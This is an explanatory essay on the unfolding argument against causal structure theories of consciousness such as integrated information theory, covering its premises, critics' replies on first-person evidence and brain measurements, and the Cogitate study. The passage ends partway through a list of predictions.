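# Replies to the unfolding argument and its authors' rejoinders

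## What does the unfolding argument claim?

The unfolding argument concludes that theories that tie consciousness to the way the parts of a system act on one another are either false or beyond scientific test. Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog put it forward in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), published in *Consciousness and Cognition*. Their main target was the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT).

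Consciousness here means experience, such as seeing a blue sky or feeling a pain. Researchers usually study it by changing what a person sees while changing the stimulus as little as possible. In visual masking, one image follows another so quickly that the person doesn't see the first. In binocular rivalry, each eye gets a different picture, and the person sees only one at a time, switching every few seconds. To find out what the person saw, the experimenter needs a report, which is anything the person says or does that shows an observer what they experience. The unfolding argument is based on this dependence on reports.

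### Causal structure theories

In the 2019 paper, a causal structure theory is one on which a system is conscious because of how its parts act on one another, whatever its outward behaviour. The paper's two examples both give loops a special role. In a recurrent network, a unit's output can travel round a loop and affect that unit again. A feedforward network has no loops, so signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones.

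Recurrent processing theory, developed by the Amsterdam neuroscientist Victor Lamme, starts from the timing of vision. Signals from the eye travel up through the visual cortex at about ten milliseconds per level and reach the whole brain within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Lamme (2006), in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, holds that this feedforward sweep produces no experience by itself, even when it activates cells that respond selectively to faces, and that experience requires higher areas to signal back to lower ones. He considered it harder to say whether such recurrence is also sufficient, but Doerig and colleagues take the theory to say that it is. As evidence, they discuss an experiment in which feedback from higher areas increased activity in the early visual cortex after about 100 milliseconds when subjects saw a figure against a background. The increase was absent when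 a mask or an anaesthetic prevented awareness of the figure.

IIT is more ambitious, and it starts from experience itself. Its proponents identify features that they take to hold of every conceivable experience, and they call these axioms. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) presents the current version, which begins with the axiom that experience exists. Five further axioms state that every experience exists for the one who has it, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite borders, and has a structure of parts and relations. The axiom that experience forms a single whole implies, for example, that someone who wakes up and sees a bedroom has one experience of the room rather than separate experiences of its left and right halves.

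The axioms concern only experience, so IIT adds postulates, which are assumptions about what a physical system must be like to account for such experience. IIT holds that to exist physically is to have causes and effects, so each axiom becomes a requirement on the system's causes and effects. For instance, the axiom that experience is a whole becomes the postulate that the system must have causes and effects upon itself that do not reduce to those of its separate parts.

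Φ (phi) measures how far a system meets that last requirement. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) gave the version that was current when the argument appeared. Roughly, one describes how the system's present state constrains its own past and future states, then divides the system into parts, disables the connections that run across the division in one direction, and checks how much the description changes. Φ is the change produced by the division that makes the least difference, and IIT identifies the amount of consciousness with Φ. A feedforward network always has a Φ of zero. Its signals run only one way, so one can always choose a cut in the direction that has no connections, which changes nothing.

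Strictly, the structure that IIT identifies with experience is a mathematical object built from these constraints. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, warn against confusing it with physical wiring. The unfolding argument requires only that rewiring a system can change this object, and Φ with it, without changing the system's behaviour. Barrett and colleagues also point out that nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system. Experimenters instead use stand-ins, such as the diversity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse, which is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in wakeful rest.

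### How unfolding works

An input–output function specifies which output a system gives for each input, whatever happens inside the system. Unfolding replaces a recurrent network with a feedforward one that has the same input–output function. The usual method is to copy the whole network once for every time step. Connections that looped back now run forward from each step's copy to the next.

A toy network, made up here purely as an illustration, has two units, A and B, which both start at 0. At each step, the new value of A is the old value of B XOR the input (XOR gives 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 when they match). The new value of B is the old value of A. So A affects B, which affects A again, and that is a loop. The network's output is the value of A after three steps. Here are two runs:

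| Step | Input, run 1 | A | B | Input, run 2 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Inputs 1,0,1 leave A at 0, and inputs 1,1,0 leave it at 1. To unfold the network, replace A and B with six units: A1 and B1 for the first step, A2 and B2 for the second, A3 and B3 for the third. A2 now takes its value from B1 and the second input, B2 copies A1, and A3 combines B2 with the third input. Every connection runs from a lower number to a higher one, so no unit can ever affect itself. Yet A3 ends with the same value as the original A for all eight possible three-step inputs. (In both networks the output works out as the first input XOR the third.)

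The copy covers a run of fixed length, so a fourth input would require adding A4 and B4. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, state more generally that any recurrent network has an equivalent feedforward network if it runs for a finite time. They add that the feedforward version can be far too large for an animal's head or an engineer's hardware.

Doerig and colleagues also appeal to a more general result, the mathematical proof that recurrent and feedforward networks are both universal function approximators. This means that either kind can approximate any input–output function as closely as one likes. The paper also gives a practical example. One research group trained a feedforward network to superhuman scores on Atari video games, and another later did the same with a recurrent network.

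IIT's proponents already knew this. Five years earlier, Oizumi and colleagues had compared a small recurrent system, with a Φ of 0.76 in the state they show, with a feedforward network that matches its behaviour over at least four time steps. They concluded that the feedforward network was a true "zombie", which behaves like a conscious system but experiences nothing. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) reaches a related result using the theory of abstract machines with finitely many states. Every such machine with a non-zero Φ has a feedforward equivalent with a Φ of zero, and in some special cases the equivalent needs no more states than the original. The two camps agreed that such pairs exist but disagreed about what follows from them.

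### Adding Φ without changing behaviour

The construction also runs in reverse, and the paper's Appendix A shows how. Take a feedforward network that computes some function F, and so has a Φ of zero. Split it at a middle layer, so that the first part computes f₁ and the second part f₂. At the split, insert a recurrent device with a very high Φ, which turns whatever it receives into something else by a function g. Directly after it, insert a feedforward network that computes the inverse, g⁻¹, and so restores the original signal. The whole chain computes

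f₂ ∘ g⁻¹ ∘ g ∘ f₁ = f₂ ∘ f₁ = F,

where the function on the right of each circle acts first. Behaviour stays exactly as it was. Since feedforward parts contribute nothing to Φ, the new network has the Φ of the inserted device, which can be as high as one likes.

The device comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson (2014) showed that a system that only multiplies its input by a certain matrix, an operation familiar from the error-correcting codes on DVDs, could have a higher Φ than any human brain. The matrix for which he gets a definite value of Φ contains repeated rows, so it has no inverse over all possible inputs. But the construction needs an inverse only for the signals that reach the device, and a designer can restrict those. Aaronson meant the example as a refutation of IIT. Tononi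 accepted the consequence and, as Aaronson recounts in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, went further, saying that even a large flat grid of XOR gates would be conscious. His position makes it hard for a defender of IIT to object to the device itself.

Appendix C applies the same method to what a system experiences. It replaces the high-Φ device with a network that, according to IIT, experiences smelling ham, and again cancels the network's effect on behaviour. The resulting system reports seeing a cat in a binocular rivalry experiment but, if IIT is right, smells ham.

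### Four premises and a dilemma

Doerig and colleagues set out the argument in four premises. In plain words:

- **P1.** Science relies on physical measurements, and in the study of consciousness those measurements rest on subjects' reports.
- **P2.** For any recurrent system there are feedforward systems with the same input–output function, and the other way round.
- **P3.** If two systems have the same input–output function, no experiment that relies on physical measurement can tell them apart, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
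- **P4.** Researchers cannot treat a measure of brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because how the brain produces consciousness is what they are trying to find out.

P3 covers brain stimulation as well as questions and button presses. According to the unfolding argument, an electrode or a magnetic pulse just supplies an input by another route. Looking inside the systems would reveal the difference in their wiring, but P4 rules out counting that difference as evidence about consciousness.

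Suppose that a recurrent system gives all the reports that a causal structure theory predicts. By P2, it has a feedforward twin that gives the same reports. If the theory's defenders accept that the twin may be conscious, the theory is false, because it says that such a system cannot be. If they maintain that the twin is unconscious, then by P3 and P4 no experiment could confirm this, and the theory is unscientific. Doerig and colleagues add that calling the twin unconscious is circular, since the only reason to think so is a prior belief in the theory. It would also leave researchers with no way to choose between IIT and recurrent processing theory, or between rival versions of Φ.

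In the paper's most concrete case, surgeons replace the recurrent parts of a person's brain that process sound with a feedforward device. The device turns the same incoming nerve impulses into the same outgoing ones as the old tissue did, so the rest of the brain works as before. The patient still says that the drizzle of rain sounds like music, and gets the same results on every hearing test. Either the patient still hears consciously, in which case causal structure theories are wrong, or conscious hearing has changed or vanished in a way that nobody, including the patient, can report. The paper concedes that the brain's sound processing may not be separable enough for such surgery, but argues that the same reasoning would then apply to an unfolded copy of the whole brain.

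Doerig and colleagues accept the findings that link stand-ins for Φ to wakefulness, and even expect waking brains to have a high Φ. They attribute this to the limited space inside a skull, since recurrent wiring usually does the same work with fewer neurons. Φ could then be a good marker of consciousness in humans without being consciousness itself.

### Functionalist theories and zombies

The argument's authors think it does not apply to functionalist theories, which hold that a system is conscious because of the functions or processes it carries out, however they are wired. Their example is global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it, making it available to many specialised processes at once. Textbook versions describe the workspace as a highly recurrent network, but the authors sketch a feedforward one, in which each layer copies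 the workspace's contents to the next and other processes can read them off at any layer. Unfolding preserves the broadcasting, so both networks count as conscious under the theory and no conflict arises. But if a defender of global workspace theory claimed that recurrence itself was essential, the argument would apply to that theory too.

By the same test, the unfolding argument can stop applying to a theory if the theory's commitments change. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) includes a table in which proponents of five theories state their commitments. The entry for recurrent processing theory now reads "functionalism", with the remark that recurrent interactions happen to carry out the relevant functions in most brains. Taken literally, that would free the theory from the dilemma, but it would also make loops inessential. The entry for IIT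 makes no such concession. It describes an experience as a cause–effect structure, not a computation, a function or a process.

An unconscious system that behaves just like a conscious one recalls the zombie argument in philosophy. That argument imagines beings that no observation could tell apart from us but that feel nothing, and concludes that no physical or functional account can explain consciousness. Doerig and colleagues see two differences. Their own argument leaves functional accounts standing, and indeed favours them. It also relies on unfolded networks, which can be mathematically proven to exist, whereas a critic can deny that zombies are possible. They are right that the networks exist, but the mathematics does not show whether a feedforward twin feels anything.

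Critics have objected to different premises. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun, who defended IIT in 2020, objected to P1 and P3. According to the blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they reworded the paper's claims to make an exception for consciousness. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022), Herzog, Schurger and Doerig call the status of first-person experience the main question in the debate. Other critics reject P4 and its ban on brain measurements. Others doubt that P2 holds in every case, or deny that functionalist theories escape the argument.

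## Can first-person experience be the foundation of a theory of consciousness?

According to P1, the first premise of the unfolding argument, any measurement of consciousness is based on subjects' reports. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, object that reports can serve this purpose only because each of us knows from our own case how experience and report are related. This matters a great deal for IIT because its axioms come from examining experience rather than from an experiment.

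### The charge of behaviourism

Methodological behaviourism is the rule that psychology should study only what outsiders can observe, namely stimuli and responses. A methodological behaviourist can accept that people have experiences but gives those experiences no part in the science. The blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* quotes a draft in which Tsuchiya and his co-authors accuse the 2019 paper of following this rule. They build instead on the link between experience and report, which they say each of us knows "by first-hand experience". Someone who burns a hand and says "that hurts" is aware of both the pain and the words. An onlooker hears only the words and has to infer the pain, which they can do because they have also been in pain and said so.

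The blog's author, a functionalist, finds the label misleading and compares the 2019 paper's approach with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett treated what people say about their experience as data on how things seem to them, and used them alongside objective measurements. Doerig and colleagues do want to explain experience, so the label doesn't fit their aim. It fits their rule of evidence better, because under P3 and P4 only outward behaviour could show whether a system as unusual as an unfolded brain is conscious.

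The phenomenology-first approach starts from features of experience and then asks what physical system could account for them. It also gives IIT's defenders an answer to the charge of circularity, because it supports their verdict on the feedforward twin from outside the theory. If people find, on examining their own experience, that it always forms a single whole, they have a reason to require unity of the physical system, and the verdict on the twin follows from that requirement. In *Can the Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness from Consciousness Itself?*, Negro describes how, on this approach, experience supplies the data for building the theory, while behaviour and brain activity serve to test it afterwards. The approach answers the charge only if introspection reveals such features reliably and the physical requirements really follow from them.

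In the same draft, Tsuchiya and his co-authors argue that many scientific theories make some predictions that nobody can test, and that IIT should be judged by its testable ones. The blog's author thought this was their best point. It would let IIT survive even if its claim about unfolded brains can't be tested. But it doesn't answer the 2019 paper's further objection that, for every system whose behaviour seems to support IIT, there could be another that behaves identically and counts against it.

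### Misplaced objectivity

In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (2021), Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, including Tononi and Haun, turned the defence into a criticism of consciousness research in general. They agree that scientific explanations must be objective, but they argue that it is a fallacy to assume that the thing explained must be objective too. That assumption would limit science to explaining what people do with their experience, and not how it feels. They also think that researchers who treat reports as the gold standard have the order backwards. "I am seeing it, so I can say it" is sensible, they write, while "I say it, so I must be seeing it" is absurd.

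Some of their evidence is clinical. Certain patients who show no behavioural response can still activate the appropriate parts of the cortex when a doctor asks them to imagine different scenes. Some patients under general anaesthesia can respond to commands if the anaesthetist leaves one arm unparalysed. Conversely, a patient's eyes may follow a target when the patient experiences nothing. These cases are good evidence against relying on any one behavioural test. They are weaker evidence against P1, because in the first two cases doctors discovered the hidden consciousness by finding another way for the patient to respond, and brain activity in response to a spoken request works much like a report.

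Ellia and colleagues also describe an imagined experiment that readers can try on themselves. Five dashed ovals flash briefly at scattered places on a large dark screen. You can say roughly where each one was, but you couldn't report all ten distances between pairs of ovals and all the distances from the ovals to the edges of the screen. Ellia and colleagues argue that you must have experienced these distances anyway, along with all the places in between, because otherwise you couldn't have seen the ovals where they were.

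In experiments of this sort, people who look briefly at a large array of letters can correctly report three or four at most, and people often fail to notice when a prominent object vanishes from a picture. This surprises them because they thought they saw the whole scene in detail. Functionalists usually conclude that the detail was an illusion. Ellia and colleagues instead hold that the experience was rich and only the capacity to report it was limited. Their argument from distances isn't decisive, since a brain might register "upper left" for one oval and "near the middle" for another without representing every interval between them. It isn't obvious that we can tell by introspection which of these happens.

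The group then uses introspection to build an explanation of why space feels extended. They describe experienced space as made of countless spots. Each spot overlaps itself, partly overlaps others, fuses with neighbours into larger spots, and includes or lies within others. They then look for a physical system whose causes and effects have the same pattern, and find it in grids of neurons connected to their neighbours, like those in visual areas at the back of the cortex. The account predicts, for example, that changing the connections in such an area would warp experienced space even if the neurons' activity stayed the same.

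One of the predictions raises the unfolding argument again. In simulations, a network with these sideways connections and a network without them can fixate a target equally well, but according to IIT only the one with them can account for the experience of space. Ellia and colleagues infer that the way space feels might change while performance doesn't. If a person could notice and describe the change, researchers could test the prediction in the ordinary way, using reports. If the person could neither describe the change nor show it in any other way, it is hard to see how researchers could find out whether it had happened.

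### The 2022 rejoinder

Herzog and colleagues reply to their critics that science works by measuring, and that experience can be measured only through reports, through brain activity and through the relation between the two. They conclude that "pure" first-person experience, meaning experience apart from all of these, can't be the scientific foundation of IIT. A theorist may still use introspection to notice and describe something about experience, but the evidence is then the description, which other people can record and compare.

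They also deny that experience can serve as ground truth, a standard for checking other things that needs no checking itself. In their view, science consists of supporting theories with data, and a feeling of certainty isn't data. One careful observer might find that experience always has definite borders, while another finds that it fades out at the edges. If each treats their own experience as ground truth, neither has any reason to give way, and no observation could settle the disagreement.

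Negro sets out, without endorsing it, a reply open to IIT's defenders. On the acquaintance view of introspection, we are in direct contact with our conscious states, so an experience is just as it appears to the person who has it. A thermometer can misread the temperature because the reading and the temperature are separate things, whereas a pain is not separate from how it feels. If that is right, the usual distinction between data and what the data are about doesn't hold for consciousness. But the reply applies only to having an experience, not to describing it. Once the two observers put what they find into words, at least one of them has made a mistake, unless their experiences really differ.

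Herzog and colleagues then argue that third-person data, which any observer can record, could never test IIT's claims about consciousness, though the theory may describe some other property well. They attribute this to the theory's definition of consciousness, which disconnects consciousness from everything measurable. If neither the amount of consciousness nor its content shows up in anything a system does, then both are epiphenomenal, meaning they exist but have no effects. They call this position "dissociative epiphenomenalism". They conclude that someone who accepts IIT can't trust reports of experience, and that because IIT's axioms rest on such reports, accepting the theory means rejecting its axioms.

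### The system that reports a cat and smells ham

The system in Appendix C of the 2019 paper shows how reports could lose their value in this way. It reports seeing a cat, but IIT implies that it smells ham. According to IIT, the part of a system with the highest Φ determines what the system experiences, and here that part is the inserted ham network. An engineer could replace it with a network for the sound of a trumpet, adjust the layers that cancel its effect, and get the same report. So the system's report doesn't depend on what it experiences according to IIT.

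This does not clearly make experience causally idle. The signal passes through the ham network, and removing only that network would garble the report. IIT also identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects, so its defenders can argue that the experience has effects. A wood stove that warms a room isn't idle just because an electric heater could have produced the same temperature. The construction therefore doesn't show that experience is epiphenomenal. It does raise the narrower problem that the report is no guide to the experience, since it would have been the same whether the system smelled ham or heard a trumpet.

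The existence of misleading systems doesn't show that humans are among them, so extending the problem to human reports requires a further premise. The ham system works only because a designer added a network and then added layers that exactly undo its effects. A brain with a detour like that would use extra neurons and energy without behaving any better, and Doerig and colleagues themselves stress that both are limited in the brain. They also expect Φ to rise and fall with consciousness in humans.

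We trust the station clock partly because we can compare it with other clocks, but we can't compare a person's report with the experience that IIT assigns to them except through more reports. Natural selection gives only limited reason to expect the two to match. It would tend to remove wasteful detours, but it acts on behaviour, and the construction implies that a brain whose reports match its experience need not behave differently from one whose reports don't. IIT therefore needs to explain why the structure it identifies with seeing a cat also leads people to say "cat".

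The work on space begins such an account. Ellia and colleagues point out that damage to visual areas can remove part of a patient's experienced space, often without the patient realising that anything is missing. If the grids in those areas both constitute the experience of space and cause what people say about it, that would explain why reports match experience. But the evidence still comes from what patients say and do, so it would persuade only those who already trust human reports.

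The charge that IIT undermines its own axioms has another weakness. The axioms are supposed to hold for every experience, and the smell of ham is also specific, unified and present to someone. Even though the ham system reports the wrong content, it would be right about its own experience if it recited the axioms, but only by luck, since its words don't depend on what it experiences.

A more serious problem is that an unfolded, feedforward copy of an IIT theorist would write down the same axioms, beginning with the axiom that experience exists, yet according to IIT the copy would have no experience. A defender can answer that the theorist's evidence is the experience itself, which the copy lacks, rather than the written axiom. This answer is consistent, so IIT doesn't refute itself. But it makes the decisive evidence something nobody else can examine, which Herzog and colleagues won't accept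 as a foundation for science.

In a later commentary, *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig raise the worry about idle consciousness against a proposal by Fleming and Michel, who associate consciousness with functions such as reality monitoring (telling perception from imagination). Herzog and Doerig object that a system could carry out these functions without consciousness, and that consciousness may then turn out to be epiphenomenal. By their own account, then, a theory doesn't escape the problem simply by naming functions instead of causal structures.

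### Evidence without reports

In 2023 some of the earlier critics gave a fuller answer, based on cases in which they think experience guides research without a report. One is the no-report paradigm, in which researchers study conscious perception by tracking subjects' eye movements or pupil size instead of asking them what they perceive. In binocular rivalry, for instance, researchers may show each eye a pattern that drifts in a different direction, and the subject's eyes tend to follow whichever pattern the subject currently sees. Not asking for reports helps researchers separate the brain activity behind seeing from the activity behind deciding and answering.

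Herzog and colleagues had replied in advance, correctly, that an eye movement is also a public measurement. Researchers can use it as a sign of what someone sees because earlier subjects' eyes moved that way when they reported seeing the pattern, so no-report experiments still depend on reports even though they don't collect them in the individual trial. The 2019 paper had already allowed for "other measurements known to reliably correlate with subjective reports".

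The critics' other case, which needs no eye tracker, is a person who is awake, paying attention, and shown a bright, isolated shape with no mask to hide it. They argue that you can infer, without asking, that the person sees the shape, because you know that you would see it in the same position and the person's brain is much like yours. This is a fair description of how people normally reason about each other, and it does rely on first-person knowledge. If nobody had ever had an experience, there would be no reason to connect bright shapes and open eyes with seeing.

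However, the inference works best in cases where theories already agree, so it adds little. Every serious theory implies that an attentive, wide-awake adult sees a bright shape. Theories disagree about faint or masked images, objects outside the focus of attention, and patients who can't respond. In those cases, nobody knows in advance whether "I would see it" is true, so experimenters have to ask. The critics concede that the easy case reveals little about how consciousness relates to processes in the brain.

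They also say that a report deserves trust when there is no reason to suspect the person of lying, the pathways from experience to speech work properly, and the person resembles us in relevant respects, such as brain structure. The ham system fails the second condition, because the layers that produce its report cancel whatever the ham network does. Other humans normally meet all three. This is a good answer to the claim that a believer in IIT must distrust all reports, but it doesn't settle anything about the feedforward twin, because the two sides disagree about whether wiring is one of the relevant respects. That disagreement makes no practical difference between two humans, since they are alike in both wiring and function.

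Another difficulty is that introspection may be unreliable. The experiments with letters and vanishing objects suggest that people make mistakes about their own experience, and Dennett and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel have both criticised introspection at length. The critics of 2023 answer by distinguishing awareness from beliefs about it. They would say that a person may be wrong about how many letters they saw clearly but can't be wrong that things appeared to them in some way, and that this appearing is what a science of consciousness has to explain.

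That distinction secures IIT's axiom that experience exists, and perhaps its axiom that experience exists for the one who has it, but IIT needs more than these. Its claims that every conceivable experience is unified and has definite borders are general descriptions, and a person could be aware of an experience and still describe it wrongly in these respects. Negro notes that some philosophers doubt whether IIT's axioms pick out essential features of experience, and that others doubt whether the list is complete. These philosophers can accept that experience is evidence and still reject IIT's description of it.

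### From experience to mathematics

Negro, who replied to the unfolding argument in 2020, is sympathetic to starting from experience but identifies a gap in IIT that would remain even if all its axioms were true. IIT moves from each axiom to a postulate by inference to the best explanation, and then from the postulates to Φ. Its claim that Φ measures consciousness, rather than some other property of complex systems, depends on every one of these steps.

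Negro describes IIT's reasoning as self-evidencing, which means that the thing explained is also the main evidence for the explanation. For example, a passer-by explains footprints in snow, and the footprints are the reason to believe there was a passer-by. Such reasoning is circular but often good. It goes wrong when several explanations fit equally well, as they would if any of a dozen people could have left the footprints. Negro argues that IIT's proponents haven't yet provided the information needed to show that their postulates fit the axioms better than the alternatives would. Ellia and colleagues aim for a "good" explanation rather than the best one, but Negro replies that IIT's proponents still treat each postulate as the only acceptable one.

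Doerig and colleagues had similarly pointed out that the axioms don't determine a single formula for Φ, and that the practical measures researchers have derived from it give very different results. Signorelli et al. also accept that theories of consciousness should explain the structure of experience, but they treat IIT's claim that this structure is identical to a causal structure as only one way to do it.

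Theorists who start from reports in experiments, like those who start from experience, end up with more theories than their evidence can separate. Negro observes that rival theories account for the same experimental data equally well, partly because researchers can't agree on whether consciousness goes beyond what a person can report. He quotes Lamme, who proposed recurrent processing theory and sees a stalemate in that debate.

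## Can brain measurements test theories such as IIT without assuming them?

Brain recordings could distinguish a brain from a feedforward copy even if the copy talked and acted exactly like the original, so they look like a way out of this stalemate. However, two premises of the unfolding argument prevent researchers from using that difference. P3 sets aside internal workings, and P4 rules out treating them in advance as evidence of consciousness.

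### The charge of circularity

Doerig and colleagues illustrate their charge of circularity with two small robots that behave identically, although only one contains loops. An engineer who opened both could confirm the difference in wiring, but would have to assume the theory being tested to conclude that only one robot is conscious. Inspecting the wiring can't settle disputes between supporters of rival theories either. If two robots both contained loops but differed in Φ, a supporter of recurrent processing theory would call both conscious, while a supporter of IIT would credit one with far more consciousness than the other, and both could cite the wiring as evidence.

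P4 allows brain scanning, provided that researchers first establish from reports what people experience and then look for the brain activity that goes with it. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed looking for principles that link people's reports of experience with their brain activity, such as a link between reports of faces and activity in a particular visual area. Doerig and colleagues reply that this approach can't support causal structure theories, because infinitely many possible systems would give the same reports with different structures inside.

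That reply is too hasty about humans. All human brains contain loops, so a link between recurrent activity and reported experience could hold for every person, even if an engineer could build a machine without that link. The possibility of such a machine matters because it allows for the 2019 paper's explanation of the link, which is that brains have loops to save space.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) concludes that nobody can directly test the predictions of theories such as IIT. In most of their answers, the critics try to test these predictions indirectly.

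### Letting the brain count as evidence

Tsuchiya and colleagues rewrite P3 so that researchers can distinguish two systems by their internal workings, as long as they have linked those workings to reports in humans. According to *A response to the unfolding argument*, they compare a human with a black box and think it fair to favour the human because we know something about what is inside. The blog's author takes this as an implicit argument against the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation alone. The rewritten premise is reasonable as a rule about confidence, since we have better grounds for thinking a human is conscious than for thinking an unfamiliar machine is. But it doesn't specify which features of the human brain the machine would need to share.

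A mathematical analysis of the unfolding argument, also from 2020, rejects P4 outright and concludes that the argument fails without it. On this view, using a brain measurement is circular only if researchers rely on the theory under test to interpret it. The analysis also concludes that the argument's premises, if accepted, would count against almost every theory of consciousness.

The perturbational complexity index (PCI), the stand-in for Φ based on the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, for example, avoids the circle. Doctors have used it to assess brain-injured patients. IIT inspired the index, but nobody has to accept IIT to use it, because researchers can check it against people whose state they already know. A strict reading of P4 also allows this.

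Whether PCI supports IIT is a separate question. Barrett and colleagues use a distinction between strong and weak IIT. Strong IIT identifies every experience, in any physical system, with the quantities the theory defines. Under weak IIT, researchers look only for features of brain activity that help explain consciousness in particular experiments. The PCI results fit both versions, and arguably global workspace theory as well.

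This limits the argument that a theory should be judged by its testable predictions even if it also makes untestable ones. General relativity describes the inside of black holes, from which no observer can send back a result, and physicists take the description seriously because the same equations succeed elsewhere. Defenders of IIT would like its claim about feedforward twins to gain credibility in the same way. But relativity's successful predictions depend on its equations, whereas the prediction that PCI falls in deep sleep doesn't depend on the claim that experience is identical to a cause–effect structure. A researcher could drop that claim, keep weak IIT, and still make the same successful prediction.

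Larissa Albantakis, one of IIT's developers, appeals to inference to the best explanation. In a 2020 commentary, Albantakis argued that research on humans suggests that consciousness needs recurrence and gives no sign that feedforward structures contribute to it, so we have little reason to think that a feedforward robot is conscious. The cerebellum is a common example. It has more neurons than the cortex, yet it seems to contribute nothing to experience, and Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, explains this by its modular and mainly feedforward anatomy. Albantakis also says there that a good explanation is precise, consistent and simple, covers and unifies many facts, and makes testable predictions.

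This kind of argument isn't circular, because it treats IIT as a hypothesis to be judged by how well it explains the facts. Its weakness is that other hypotheses explain them too. The cerebellum differs from the cortex in function as well as wiring, and a global workspace theorist can say that it contributes nothing to experience because it doesn't broadcast information to the rest of the brain. Wiring and function vary together in the human brain, so facts about which parts matter for experience rarely show which of the two is responsible.

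### Disrupting the loops

The critics of 2023, who defended first-person evidence, propose testing whether recurrent processing is necessary for consciousness by using magnetic stimulation to disrupt it briefly in one area of the brain. Researchers would try this on themselves or on volunteers and see whether the experience changed. Drugs, or light that controls specially modified neurons, might serve the same purpose. To test whether recurrence is also sufficient, the researchers could strengthen the recurrent connections while someone is in dreamless sleep and see whether the person begins to dream.

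Researchers could interpret the result without accepting IIT or recurrent processing theory. If the volunteer reported no change even though the loops had stopped working, that would count against the idea that human experience needs them. So the hypothesis is falsifiable in humans, and the charge of circularity doesn't apply to this experiment.

It would, however, leave the original question open, because disrupting the loops also disrupts whatever work they do. A functionalist would expect experience to change as well. To separate the two views, surgeons would have to replace the loops with a feedforward circuit that does the same work, like the hearing implant in the 2019 paper. The predictions then look like this:

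| Intervention | If experience depends on the loops themselves | If experience depends on the work that the loops do |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation disrupts the loops | Experience changes, and so do reports | Experience changes, and so do reports |
| An equivalent feedforward circuit replaces the loops | Experience changes or disappears, but reports stay the same | Experience and reports both stay the same |

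Disrupting the brain's recurrent loops can produce a visible result, but functionalism and the view that experience is a particular kind of brain process predict the same one. The two views disagree about what would happen if the loops were replaced, but the person's reports would be the same either way. The critics of 2023 anticipate the objection that the loops should be replaced and not just disrupted. They answer that their test still shows whether recurrence matters in humans, and say explicitly that it isn't meant to choose between the two views.

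In their 2022 rejoinder, Herzog and colleagues claim that no experiment on third-person data can test IIT as a theory of consciousness. They are right about replacement. But the claim is too strong if they mean that no experiment could count against anything IIT implies about human experience, because the disruption experiment could.

Albantakis mentions two more distinctive predictions of IIT: silent neurons that are able to fire can contribute to experience, and changing the connections within the conscious part of the brain should change experience even if its activity stays the same. Researchers are already working on a test of the first prediction. Both predictions separate IIT from theories based only on activity. But a person can report a change only if activity changes somewhere, at least in the areas that control speech, so a positive result would also show that the intervention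 had altered what the brain does.

### Restricting the tests to humans

Another response is to leave feedforward brains out of the tests. Albantakis holds that theories of consciousness can be validated only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. The critics of 2023 would likewise build and test theories on humans, and perhaps on animals with similar brains. For very different systems, they say researchers can either stay silent, which the critics call a "humility principle", or argue separately for extending the human findings, for example by analogy.

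The restriction weakens one side of the 2019 dilemma. Doerig and colleagues say that IIT is false if the feedforward twin is conscious. But the twin can't refute IIT as long as nobody knows whether it is conscious, and neither behaving like a human nor having loops proves that an unfamiliar system is conscious.

This restriction is a serious limitation for IIT in particular, because its proponents present it as an account of consciousness in any physical system. A researcher who makes no claims about anything unlike a human can't say that feedforward computers are unconscious or that a grid of logic gates is conscious, and is left with something close to weak IIT. The restriction also doesn't clearly exclude the patient with the hearing implant, who is a human adult, can report, and has an ordinary brain apart from one replaced part. A defender could exclude this patient because of the wiring,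 but that would reopen the dispute over whether wiring is a relevant respect.

IIT's proponents don't confine themselves to humans in practice. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch co-wrote, sets out tests on monkeys and mice. These animals' brains are similar enough to ours for the critics' exception to cover them. But the animals can't describe what they experience, so the experimenters have to rely on signs of experience identified in research on people.

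### The Cogitate study

The largest test of IIT so far used only human participants. The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of IIT and of global workspace theory, along with researchers committed to neither. They agreed on predictions and pass-or-fail criteria before the data came in, and the neutral teams ran the experiments. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the results for 256 participants. Of these, 120 were scanned with magnetic resonance imaging, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded from outside the head, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull.

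Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button for a few rare targets. Everything was easy to see, so the researchers could assume, without asking every time, that people saw each picture for as long as it was shown. That assumption doesn't come from IIT, so the study avoids the circular reasoning described in P4.

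IIT's supporters expected the physical basis of visual experience to lie mainly towards the back of the cortex. They made three predictions:

- Activity there should reveal what a person sees, and adding signals from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, should not help.
- Activity specific to the picture should last as long as the picture does.
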